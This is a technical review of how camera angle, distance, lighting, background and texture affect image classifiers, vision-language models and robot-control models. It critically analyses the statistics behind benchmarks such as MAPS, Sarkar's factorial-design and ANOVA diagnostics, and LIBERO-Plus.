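MAPS has 2,618 meshes (3D object models) in 560 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Galella and colleagues searched Sketchfab, an online library of 3D models, for each class. They kept realistic models made by people, removed scenery such as display stands, and split files that held several chairs into separate objects. The collection has more inanimate objects than animals and leans towards typical classes rather than narrow ones such as dog breeds.

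Every object was scaled so that its furthest point lies 0.5 units from its centre. A thimble and a golf cart therefore look about the same size from the same distance, but a long, thin object such as a flagpole covers far fewer pixels than a ball.

A user can set nine factors:

| | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | direction around the object (azimuth) | full circle |
| | elevation | 0–180° |
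| | roll (sideways tilt) | full circle |
| | distance | 1–8 units |
| Light | direction around the object | full circle |
| | elevation | 0–180° |
| | power | 0.1–1 |
| Background | hue | full circle |
| | saturation | 0–1 |

In MAPS, the object stays in the centre and keeps its own texture, and a single lamp lights it against a plain coloured background. Users can therefore measure the effect of moving the light, but they can't yet change the texture, cover part of the object or put other objects beside it.

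To check that the meshes are recognizable, Galella and colleagues searched for a scene of each mesh that a network classified correctly. The search tries six random scenes, shifts towards those in which the network gives the correct class a higher probability, and repeats this up to 100 times. If it fails, it starts again from a new point, up to ten times in all. They ran it with AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/16. Only five of the 2,618 meshes failed with all three networks, and those five passed once the camera could come closer than 1 unit.

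This test is lenient because a search through as many as 6,000 pictures can find one that passes by chance, so passing doesn't show that a mesh looks like its class from most angles. People also inspected every mesh by eye, which is better evidence, but Galella and colleagues don't report how often people could name the objects in the rendered scenes.

### Sampling the scenes

A grid over nine factors quickly becomes too large. Even three values per factor give 3⁹ = 19,683 scenes for each object, and testing only three distances shows little about how accuracy changes between 1 and 8 units.

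Galella and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling instead. For 5,000 images, the program divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal intervals and takes one value from each. It then shuffles each factor's values separately and combines them into scenes. With only four images, one would show the object between 1 and 2.75 units away, another between 2.75 and 4.5, and so on. The saturations would be spread out in the same way but in a different order. The images cover each factor's range evenly, and the shuffling keeps the factors nearly uncorrelated.

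The images cover combinations of factor values much more sparsely. Splitting each factor's range in half gives 512 combinations, with an average of about ten of the 5,000 images in each. Splitting each range into thirds gives 19,683 combinations, at least 14,683 of which would have no image. The sample is large enough to estimate average effects and interactions between two factors, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when five or six factors have particular values.

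The sensitivity analysis used 500,000 images covering 100 of the 560 classes, with one mesh per class, which makes the results for individual classes hard to interpret. Galella and colleagues report that models nearly always had trouble with the eel and consistently recognized the soccer ball. The models could have trouble with eels in general or only with this particular mesh. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy on one 3D model can be very different from accuracy on photographs of the same class.

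### Regression on the decision margin

For each image, Galella and colleagues calculated the decision margin,

y = z_c − max z_i (i ≠ c),

where z_c is the logit of the correct class, c. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and it ignores changes that affect every class alike. If brighter light adds 2 to all 1,000 logits, the correct class's logit rises but the margin and the answer stay the same.

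They then fitted a linear regression for each model and mesh,

y = Xβ + ε,

where X holds the factor values for all the images, β is a list of coefficients, and ε is whatever the factors don't explain. The fit chooses the β that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible.

Before fitting, they standardized the margin and every factor by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A coefficient of −0.5 for distance then means increasing distance by one standard deviation (about 2 units here) lowers the margin by half a standard deviation. Because the factors are nearly uncorrelated, each coefficient is close to the ordinary correlation between that factor and the margin, and its square is roughly the share of the margin's variance that the factor explains.

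Factors that run in a circle need another step. A roll of 359° is almost the same as a roll of 1°, but the numbers are far apart. Galella and colleagues replaced each such angle with its cosine and sine, which are close together when the angles are, and combined the two coefficients into one:

|β| = √(β_cos² + β_sin²).

Standardized coefficients rank the factors within a model, but they don't measure how often any of them causes an error. Suppose that as an object moves away, one model's margin falls from 20 to 10 and another's falls from 2 to −8. If distance is the only factor that matters, both models get a coefficient close to −1, although the first is always right and the second is mostly wrong.

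### Curves and combinations

A straight line can't describe the effect of a factor that harms a model's predictions at both ends of its range. Suppose a model's margin for a chair is −2 from directly above, 4 from the side and −2 from directly below. The best-fitting line is flat, so a linear regression would give elevation a coefficient of zero, even though elevation determines whether the model is right.

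Galella and colleagues therefore fitted a second regression with squares and products of the factors. The squares capture curves like the one for the chair, and the products capture interactions between pairs of factors. The nine factors take up 13 columns because some are encoded as a cosine and a sine, and adding all squares and products brings the total to 104.

Many of these columns overlap. For example, cos² + sin² always equals 1, so either square can be calculated from the other. Ordinary regression can't decide how to divide an effect between such columns and may give one a huge positive coefficient and the other a huge negative one. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty for large coefficients:

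minimize ‖Zγ − y‖² + α‖γ‖²,

where Z holds the 104 columns, γ their coefficients, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

They calculated each factor's weight by adding up the absolute values of all coefficients that involve it. An interaction between distance and saturation counts towards both factors, so the weights are not shares of a total. A circular factor such as roll appears in 27 columns, compared with 14 for distance. If this affects the ranking at all, it should favour roll, so it can't explain why distance scored high.

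They tested both regressions on images that had played no part in the fit. They split each mesh's images into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine, and measured

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

on the tenth, where ŷ is the predicted margin and ȳ is the average margin. They repeated this for each part and averaged the results. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the regression does no better than guessing the average. They plot the held-out R² for every model and mesh, and it differs between both. Anyone using the coefficients should look at it first. If R² were 0.3 for a model's margins on the eel, the linear coefficients would describe only 30% of the variation in those margins.

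Galella and colleagues also checked that 5,000 images per mesh were enough by tracking how the coefficients changed as they added more. The check doesn't establish whether they used enough objects, because more images of one eel can't show whether a second eel would give the same coefficients.

### What 20 models had in common

The 20 networks ranged from AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to the largest ConvNeXt, with 84.1%. Older convolutional networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 generally had lower accuracy across the sampled scenes, while transformers did well on more classes.

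In the linear regression, distance had the largest average coefficient, and moving the camera away consistently lowered the margin. Roll, background saturation and elevation also mattered considerably, while the power and position of the light mattered less. When Galella and colleagues added squared terms, elevation stood out because margins fell steeply if the camera was far above or far below the object. Distance and elevation were among the top three factors in all 20 models, whatever their accuracy.

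Galella and colleagues interpret this as a direct measurement of capture bias, assuming that ImageNet contains few distant objects and few extreme angles. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often such views occur in ImageNet. Such images may also contain less information. An object that fills a 224-pixel image at a distance of 1 is about 28 pixels wide at a distance of 8, and a mug seen from directly below looks like a disc. People might fail on some of the same images. Testing people on them would help separate the two explanations, as would testing a network trained on more of these views.

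The program also chose elevations evenly across 0–180°, which overrepresents extreme views. A third of the images show the object from within 30° of straight above or straight below, compared with 13% if every direction in space were equally likely.

All 20 networks learned from the same labelled ImageNet photographs, so their shared weakness could come from that training set. Galella and colleagues call the weakness "near-universal", but that description applies only to models trained this way. They didn't test any model trained on captioned images, the type that closed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet.

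The MAPS paper also states that MAPS is for comparing models under the same controlled conditions, not for measuring robustness in deployment. A plain blue background can make an object harder to pick out, but it can't suggest the wrong class, as a lawn typical of dog photos can when it appears behind an insect.

### How the models differed

To compare models, Galella and colleagues put each model's coefficients in a table with a row for every object and a column for every factor. They then calculated the Frobenius distance between tables, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries. They grouped models with small distances between them.

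AlexNet differed from all the other models. Modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt grouped with the transformers rather than with older convolutional networks. (One sentence in the results describes recent convolutional networks and transformers as forming "distinct clusters", which could mean the opposite, but the abstract and discussion clearly support this grouping.) Galella and colleagues conclude that detailed design choices matter more than whether a network is convolutional. ConvNeXt uses several such choices from transformers, including the way it splits the image into patches at the start.

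The grouping also fits two other explanations. The three ConvNeXts and five transformers all have at least 79.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while none of the 12 older networks exceeds 77.7%, so the models may group by accuracy. The newer networks also had newer training recipes, and training alone can change a network's behaviour a great deal, as Hermann and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues showed with ResNet-50. Running MAPS on a ResNet-50 trained with an old recipe and another trained with a new one would show how much of the grouping comes from training.

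The Frobenius distance between two models' coefficients also depends on how well the regression fits each model. Suppose one model has coefficients of −0.8 for distance and −0.4 for saturation, and another has −0.4 and −0.2. Distance matters twice as much as saturation in both, but the Frobenius distance between them is 0.45 because the regression explains 80% of the variance for the first and 20% for the second. AlexNet may be far from the other models partly because its margins are harder to predict from the nine factors, rather than because it ranks them differently.

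Comparing ResNet-18 with GoogLeNet avoids the problem of unequal accuracy. They score 69.76% and 69.78% on ImageNet and also match on the MAPS images, but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power. This is the clearest evidence in the study that scene factors can affect equally accurate models differently.

Galella and colleagues rendered one strawberry 10,000 times, combining 100 background hues with 100 camera directions. The two networks were confident in clearly different parts of that range. This example supports the general point, but the average coefficients differed on two other factors.

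### Why rankings depend on the tested range

A standardized coefficient measures how much of the variation in the margin comes from a factor, and that depends on how far the factor varied. Suppose a model's margin follows the rule

margin = 5 − d − 2s,

where d is the distance and s is the background saturation, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. The standardized coefficient for distance is its slope (−1) multiplied by the standard deviation of d and divided by the standard deviation of the margin. A factor that varies evenly over a range of length L has a standard deviation of L ÷ √12.

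If d runs from 1 to 8, its standard deviation is 7 ÷ √12 = 2.02. The saturation term 2s has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the margin's standard deviation is √(2.02² + 0.58²) = 2.10. The coefficient for distance is therefore −2.02 ÷ 2.10 = −0.96. The table compares this range of distances with a narrower one.

| Range of distance | Coefficient for distance | Coefficient for saturation | Images the model gets right |
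|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | −0.96 | −0.27 | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | −0.45 | −0.89 | 100% |

The model is the same in both rows, but the more important factor changes from distance to saturation. A factor can also dominate the regression without causing any errors. Saturation has a large coefficient in a test where the margin never falls below 1, so the model makes no mistakes.

Only the standardized coefficients change, because in the original units the margin falls by 1 for every unit of distance in both tests. Reporting the slopes in original units as well would make results from different ranges easier to compare, but only where the relationship is roughly linear.

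The same problem arises whenever people analyse computer models with many inputs. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) warns that the ranges chosen for the inputs can considerably affect the results. As a remedy, it describes collecting plausible ranges from the literature, drawing many sets of ranges from them, and repeating the analysis for each set.

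*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) analyses DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, under 19 sets of assumptions about how much the inputs vary. Climate sensitivity, which is how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, explained the most variation under all 19. A ranking that holds across several sets of assumptions is much stronger evidence than one from a single set.

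A similar check on MAPS would need no new images. About 714 of the 5,000 pictures of each mesh have a distance between 1 and 2, and refitting the regression on those would show whether distance still matters most at close range. Light was the worst factor for every model in PUG: ImageNet but a minor one in MAPS, possibly because the two datasets cover different ranges of brightness.

### Factorial designs

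Rendering 5,000 images per object takes time, and statisticians have long used designs that need far fewer tests to study several factors. A factorial design gives each factor a few fixed values, often two, and tests every combination, called a run. Five factors with two values each need 2⁵ = 32 runs. A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset of them.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes such designs for vision models. Its plan for five factors has eight runs, one for each combination of factors A, B and C. The rules D = AB and E = AC set the other two factors. If − is a factor's usual value and + is its changed value, D is + whenever A and B have the same sign, and E is + whenever A and C do.

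In this plan, D has the same pattern of signs as the interaction between A and B, so no analysis of the eight runs can separate the two effects. Sarkar wrongly describes the main effects as unconfounded, meaning that the estimate for one factor contains no other effect.

We can illustrate the consequence with the invented model from the beginning, which had 50% accuracy on small objects in front of unusual backgrounds. Here we assume that only size and background affect its accuracy.

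| Run | A: small object | B: unusual background | C: unusual angle | D: dim light | E: new texture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 95% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 85% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 90% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 50% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 95% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 85% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 90% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 50% |

Average accuracy is 72.5% in the four runs with dim light and 87.5% in the other four. Under this plan, dim light therefore appears to lower accuracy by 15 points, although light has no effect on this model. The whole difference comes from the interaction between size and background.

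Statisticians describe this risk with a design's resolution. Multiplying a column of signs by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I, so D = AB implies I = ABD, and E = AC implies I = ACE. Multiplying these two gives I = BCDE. *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines resolution as the number of letters in the shortest of these products, or "words", which is three here. Sarkar labels the plan resolution IV, which would keep main effects separate from two-factor interactions, but NIST lists five factors in eight runs as resolution III, which mixes them.

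Using more runs solves this. According to NIST, a 16-run plan for five factors reaches resolution V, which separates the main effects and two-factor interactions from one another. The plan would still be a poor way to study elevation, because it tests only two values of each factor and so can't detect a curve. The invented chair has the same margin from directly above and directly below, so a test of those two views would find no effect of elevation.

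Sarkar's mistake doesn't affect the published results, because the experiments used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images instead of the eight-run plan. Sarkar acknowledges that using balanced sets is more favourable.

### Analysis of variance

Sarkar analysed these images with analysis of variance (ANOVA). For each factor, the method groups the images by the factor's value and compares the model's average loss, a measure of its error, across the groups. The result is

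F = variation between groups ÷ variation within groups.

With N images in g groups, the numerator of F is Σ nⱼ(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² ÷ (g − 1), where nⱼ is the number of images in group j, ȳⱼ is their average loss and ȳ is the average loss over all images. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between each image's loss and its group average, divided by N − g. If a factor has no effect, F is usually close to 1.

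For example, suppose three dark images have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and three bright ones have losses of 0, 1 and 2. The variation between groups is 1.5 and the variation within them is 1, so F is 1.5, which could easily arise by chance. With ten times as many images and the same pattern of losses, F would be 21.8, although the effect of darkness would be the same size. A larger F therefore means stronger evidence of an effect, but not necessarily a larger effect.

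Sarkar tested the method on a small network trained to have two weaknesses. The network had to name the shape in images from dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts. In the 30,000 training images, squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so position alone was enough to identify the shape. The training images also had only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The table gives the results on balanced images. The share of variation can be calculated from F and the number of values.

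| Factor | Number of values | F | Share of variation in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8.1% |
| Scale | 6 | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 26.5% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Shape has the highest F-statistic, but orientation explains more than three times as much of the variation as shape does. The effect of the missing orientations is clear, and accuracy also dropped most on orientations absent from the training data.

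Sarkar also counts the shortcut as found, because the F value for horizontal position was too high to be due to chance. But the signal is weak, since horizontal position explained only 1.3% of the variation, and a factor with 32 values would explain about 0.6% by chance alone. By Sarkar's rule, a factor irrelevant to the task counts as a shortcut if its F value is statistically significant and it isn't a gap in the training data. Scale and vertical position also had significant F values, so under a strict reading they would count as shortcuts too, although Sarkar had planted no bias in either.

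Comparing average losses is a poor way to find this kind of shortcut. Consider a network that responds only to position:

| | Left | Middle | Right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | right | wrong | wrong | 33% |
| Ellipse | wrong | right | wrong | 33% |
| Heart | wrong | wrong | right | 33% |
| Average accuracy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Position determines every answer, but average accuracy is the same in all three places. The effect of position comes entirely from its interaction with shape, which Sarkar's analysis of one factor at a time leaves out. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with strong interactions may require analyzing several factors together, and this type of planted shortcut creates a strong interaction.

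### Using the results to choose training data

Sarkar then used the diagnosis to choose 3,000 extra training images. Of these, 2,000 showed the missing orientations and 1,000 formed pairs that differed only in horizontal position. Accuracy on balanced test images rose from 49.9% to 79.0%, which shows that the diagnosed weaknesses were real.

Drawing the same number of images at random from the balanced set raised accuracy to 82.4%, and a related method, domain randomization, reached 85.1%, so the experiment doesn't show that a diagnosis is the best way to choose training data. Sarkar treats these two results as an ideal reference because they rely on balanced data, but anyone who can generate images with chosen orientations and positions can usually generate random ones too. Targeting might be worthwhile when there are too many factors to vary at random, but neither of Sarkar's training experiments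 tested this.

One reason for the difference may be that Sarkar generated the images with new orientations by drawing their other factors from the original training distribution. Most of the extra images would therefore have repeated the link between shape and position.

ANOVA can also test the image generator. In a third experiment, Sarkar compared a correct generator with a faulty one that made objects 30% larger in one drawing style and 21% smaller in another. With the faulty generator, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. This check could be useful for diffusion models, which tend to change several properties at once. But it relied on a correct generator for comparison. Without one, a high F for style might just mean that the vision model is sensitive to style.

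In the remaining experiment, a network labeled every pixel in computer-generated scenes. During training, five of six factors never varied. Sarkar added targeted scenes and pairs of scenes that differed in a single factor, and penalized the network when its activations differed between the two images of a pair. The score, mean intersection over union, rose from 0.948 to 0.998. With random scenes, it was 1.000.

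| Factor | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |

Sarkar calls the rise in the last two rows sensitivity transfer and suggests that a network prevented from using one irrelevant cue has spare capacity to use others. In the dSprites experiment, F for scale also rose, from 5.8 to 26.3. The penalty also lowered accuracy there, from 79.0% to 75.1%.

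The F values alone aren't enough to show that the network became more sensitive to camera angle, because F is a ratio. Suppose the loss has a variance of 100 before the correction, and camera angle accounts for 1 of that. If the correction reduces the total variance to 2.5 but leaves the effect of camera angle unchanged, camera angle now accounts for 40% of the variance, and F rises steeply. The network's score was almost perfect after the correction, so its loss can't have varied much. Comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after the correction would show whether the effect itself had grown.

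## Scene-factor tests of vision-language and robot-control models

Most scene-factor results come from image classifiers, but many newer systems answer in words or control a robot. Vision-language models take in images and text. Some, such as CLIP, only score how well a caption fits an image, while chat models such as GPT-4o and Gemini answer questions. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Camera angle, background and lighting can affect all these models, but it is harder than with classifiers to tell whether a failure, such as a wrong answer or a dropped cup, is due to the model's vision.

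### What changes when a model answers in words

An ImageNet classifier always chooses from the same list of classes. For a vision-language model, the researcher decides which answers to offer, and that choice affects the score. A model that confuses mugs with bowls would do badly on a picture of a mug if the options were "mug" and "bowl", but well if they were "mug" and "bicycle".

The wording of the question and the order of the options can also affect a model's answers. A 3-point drop from a new viewpoint might disappear if the researcher rephrased the question. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 19,452 items, each of which tests one fact with different viewpoints, equivalent wordings and different orders of options. The paper also estimates how much these changes reduce the logit margin between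 the model's initial answer and the other options, a quantity similar to the decision margin in MAPS. Estimating this requires access to the model's internal values, so outside researchers can't do it for models that companies offer only as an online service.

A model may also guess the right answer without using the image. *PUG* gives an example from ARO, an earlier test in which a model chooses between "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse". Only the first makes sense, whatever the picture shows. Rerunning a test without the images shows how often a model can guess correctly.

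Companies rarely disclose their chat models' training data, so a high score on web photographs could mean that those photographs were in it. Newly rendered images avoid this problem, but researchers still can't tell whether a viewpoint that is rare in ImageNet was also rare in the model's training data.

### PUG: SPAR and its staged questions

PUG: SPAR (2023), made by the same researchers as PUG: ImageNet, tests models like CLIP. Its 43,560 rendered images combine 10 backgrounds, 32 animals, four positions (left, right, top and bottom) and four textures. For each image, the model picks the best caption from a list. The questions add one element at a time to show where a model starts to fail.

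| What the caption must get right | Captions to choose from |
|---|---|
| Background | 10 |
| Background and one animal | 320 |
| Background, one animal and its position | 640 |
| Background and two animals | 5,120 |
| Background, two animals and their positions | 10,240 |

A sixth stage asks about two animals and their textures, such as a blue elephant and a red camel.

Most models recognized the backgrounds. Their accuracy on single animals varied widely, and they did much worse with two animals than with one. Accuracy drops between stages partly because the list of captions gets longer. Adding a position doubles the list, so if a model recognized every animal and background but guessed the animal's position, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

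A second version of the test avoids this by offering only two captions, one correct and one with the positions swapped, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the range of accuracy across ten models, including several versions of CLIP.

| | Left or right | Top or bottom |
|---|---|---|
| One animal | 46.7–52.0% | 50.5–66.9% |
| Two animals | 53.2–56.2% | 51.2–60.3% |

Training CLIP on about 250,000 additional rendered images with captions raised its average score on ARO from 57.3% to 65.4%. It barely changed CLIP's scores on PUG: SPAR's left-or-right questions, which went from 49.8% to 50.8% with one animal and from 54.4% to 54.2% with two. The gain on ARO may therefore have come mostly from learning which captions sound plausible.

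These left-or-right questions test whether a model can tell where the elephant is, while a test of a classifier's sensitivity to position checks whether its answer stays the same, as it should, wherever the elephant stands. A model could recognize the elephant equally well on both sides and still score 50% on the left-or-right questions.

### Left and right in newer models

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, found that ten models of the same type, from CLIP to SigLIP 2, still score near chance at telling left from right, even though SigLIP 2 did very well on ObjectNet.

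Such a model first computes features for each patch of the image. It then pools them into one list of numbers, z, and compares this list with a similar one for the caption. A score near chance could mean that z doesn't record which object is on the left, or that it does but the comparison with captions doesn't pick it up. To find out, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolated the part of z that changes sign when the image is mirrored:

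z⁻ = ½ [z(image) − z(mirror image)].

One test used photographs of object pairs in which only one object moves. A simple classifier trained on z⁻ could tell left from right with 77–99% accuracy, depending on the model. z⁻ therefore contained the information, but ordinary captions did not recover it for nine of the ten models, which stayed near chance even after a search through a million captions.

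In other images, the information was missing from z. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background, z encoded whether they were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the models it barely encoded which object was in which position. The patch features still contained that information, which a near-chance score alone would not have shown. Calculating positions directly from those features, without retraining, raised left-or-right accuracy on a large photo collection from 51–53% to 81–96%.

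Chat models have also struggled with spatial questions. In *SpatialRGPT* (2024), GPT-4V scored 46.7% on left and right, barely more than the 42.9% that GPT-4 scored without the images. Models trained specially for spatial questions scored 99–100%, so the task was solvable. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that require looking at the image. The best model scored 48.1%, compared with 98.4% for people.

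More recently, *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" and 83% of "right of" questions. The higher scores suggest progress but don't measure it, because these benchmarks use different images and questions.

### Changing the viewpoint for chat models

Several newer tests change the camera position, though most also require reasoning about the change. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on synthetic images, including Minecraft sequences in which the camera turned or moved. The models matched people only on the two simplest tasks. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning consistently improved performance.

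*MultiView-Bench* (2026) tested 15 Claude, Gemini and GPT models, all of which scored below 34% from a single view. With six views, all eight newer models improved, by 25.5 points on average. The gain shows that these newer models can combine views, but because extra views add information, it doesn't show whether their answers stay the same when the camera moves.

In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) asked models where objects would be relative to each other from an unseen viewpoint. They found that accuracy on isolated questions substantially overestimates how consistent a model's answers are across viewpoints. The benchmark also presents scenes as text with object coordinates, so wrong answers on these versions can't be due to poor vision.

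In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most models asked to judge how far a task had progressed did substantially worse when the example and the new image came from different camera viewpoints. Prompting GPT-5 to reason about progress brought only modest improvements and often reduced accuracy when the viewpoint stayed the same.

Changes to the whole image are easier to test. *VLM-RobustBench* tested 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 133 combinations of alteration type and strength, and found that model size did not determine robustness.

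### People and models on unusual poses

Models did poorly at extreme angles in MAPS, but those results don't show whether people would also fail on such images. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people and models directly in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes without a background, so only rotation could cause a difference between an object's upright and rotated images.

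The test had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated that an EfficientNet classifier recognized, and 45 rotated that it didn't. For each image, people and models chose between the correct label and a wrong one based on EfficientNet's predictions. The 24 participants saw each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and later again without a time limit.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
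| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

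With enough time, people recognized almost every rotated object. Images of unusual poses therefore usually contain enough information to choose between two labels, which supports the view that the models' errors aren't just due to uninformative images. However, naming the object without a choice of labels would be harder, and the study didn't test the long distances that also lowered margins in MAPS.

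Ollikka and colleagues chose their images in a way that exaggerates the classifiers' weakness. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but it had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images they used. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet recognized and 54.2% on the others. Weighting these figures by how often EfficientNet fails on random poses gives an average of about 76% instead of 67.1%, which is still far below the human score.

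Claude 3 Opus may have scored low partly because Ollikka and colleagues counted any answer outside the two options as wrong. A model that replied "neither" would lose points even if it would have guessed correctly when forced to choose. The test also used fewer than 100 rotated images, so Claude's score of 45.8% is too close to 50% to show that it did worse than chance.

With 40 milliseconds to view each image, people were about as accurate as the classifiers but made different mistakes. For example, the classifiers labeled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. They could not determine why Gemini did so well. The model may have compared both labels with the image, as people can, or trained on different data.

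*RotBench* (2025) tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the related task of estimating how far a photograph had been rotated. This is different from recognizing a rotated object. Of 50 photographs, there were five on which both models were right at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four on which both were wrong at all three angles.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models released in 2026 on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people solved 96.1%. Without the images, GPT-5.5 solved 2.4%, so guessing contributed little. The test doesn't vary viewpoint, background or lighting separately, so it can't show how much each one affects these models.

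### Vision foundation models in Unreal Engine

Vision foundation models are large models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, that people adapt to many tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, tested them on objects rendered in Unreal Engine 5. Leinberger left out chat models to avoid the effects of prompts.

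Many of these models have no list of classes to choose from, so Leinberger compared each render's features with those of labelled ImageNet photographs and chose the class by a vote among the closest matches. DINOv2-L, the large version of DINOv2, had the highest overall accuracy on the main dataset, 38.6%, compared with 81.1% on ImageNet. The table shows the difference between the best and worst setting of each factor, in percentage points. The ResNet-50 figures come from its usual class scores instead of this vote.

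| Factor | Settings | DINOv2-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 5 | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| Material | 6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Background | 6 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Lighting | 6 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Fog | 2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

ResNet-50 lost a larger share of its accuracy than DINOv2-L between the front and top-down camera views. Its accuracy fell by 90%, from 18.6% to 1.9%, while DINOv2-L's fell by 59%, from 43.8% to 18.1%. DINOv2-L lost more percentage points, but only because ResNet-50 had less accuracy to lose.

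The smaller differences are uncertain because each setting has only 160 images. Leinberger reports that fog slightly improved accuracy, but the gain was three more correct images for DINOv2-L and one for ResNet-50. The effects of camera position and material on DINOv2-L are much more certain because they changed the number of correct images by 41 and 34, respectively.

Lighting had little effect on DINOv2-L here, unlike in PUG: ImageNet, probably because four of Leinberger's six lighting settings change the light's colour instead of its intensity. DINOv2-L did best in dim light.

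The top-down result extends the finding from MAPS to a model trained without ImageNet's labels. But it doesn't rule out capture bias in ImageNet, because the program matches renders to ImageNet photographs. If few of those photographs show objects from above, a top-down render may match the wrong class even when the model's features are good.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found a similar result with real objects seen from several sides. DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 segmented objects from new viewpoints better than models trained with captions, but all the models did worse as the viewpoint changed.

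### Robot-control models in LIBERO-Plus

The usual measure of a robot's performance is the share of attempts in which it completes the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. The models were OpenVLA, three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. Their success rates on the original tasks ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%.

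Fei and colleagues then changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the resulting drop in success, in percentage points, with averages calculated from their results for all ten models.

| What changed | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, angle or field of view of the main camera | 62.1 | 19.1 (π0-fast) | 90.9 (UniVLA) |
| Starting position of the robot arm | 60.1 | 44.9 (UniVLA) | 87.6 (π0) |
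| Image noise, blur and similar faults | 39.8 | 9.7 (π0-fast) | 70.3 (Nora) |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 15.2 (π0-fast) | 60.9 (UniVLA) |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 (OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training) | 72.1 (OpenVLA) |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 14.0 (OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training) | 49.7 (OpenVLA) |
| Textures of the table and surroundings | 23.1 | 2.8 (OpenVLA-OFT, main camera only) | 64.6 (WorldVLA) |

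The arm's starting position matters almost as much as the camera, even though changing it leaves the objects and the main camera in place. A model can therefore fail because it can't plan a movement from an unfamiliar position, even if it recognizes everything on the table.

Some robots have a second camera on the wrist. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by 37.4 points, while that of the version without a wrist camera fell by 78.5. Fei and colleagues conclude that a wrist camera makes models more robust to changes of viewpoint. But the test moved only the main camera, so the wrist camera may have helped simply by providing a view that the test did not change. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

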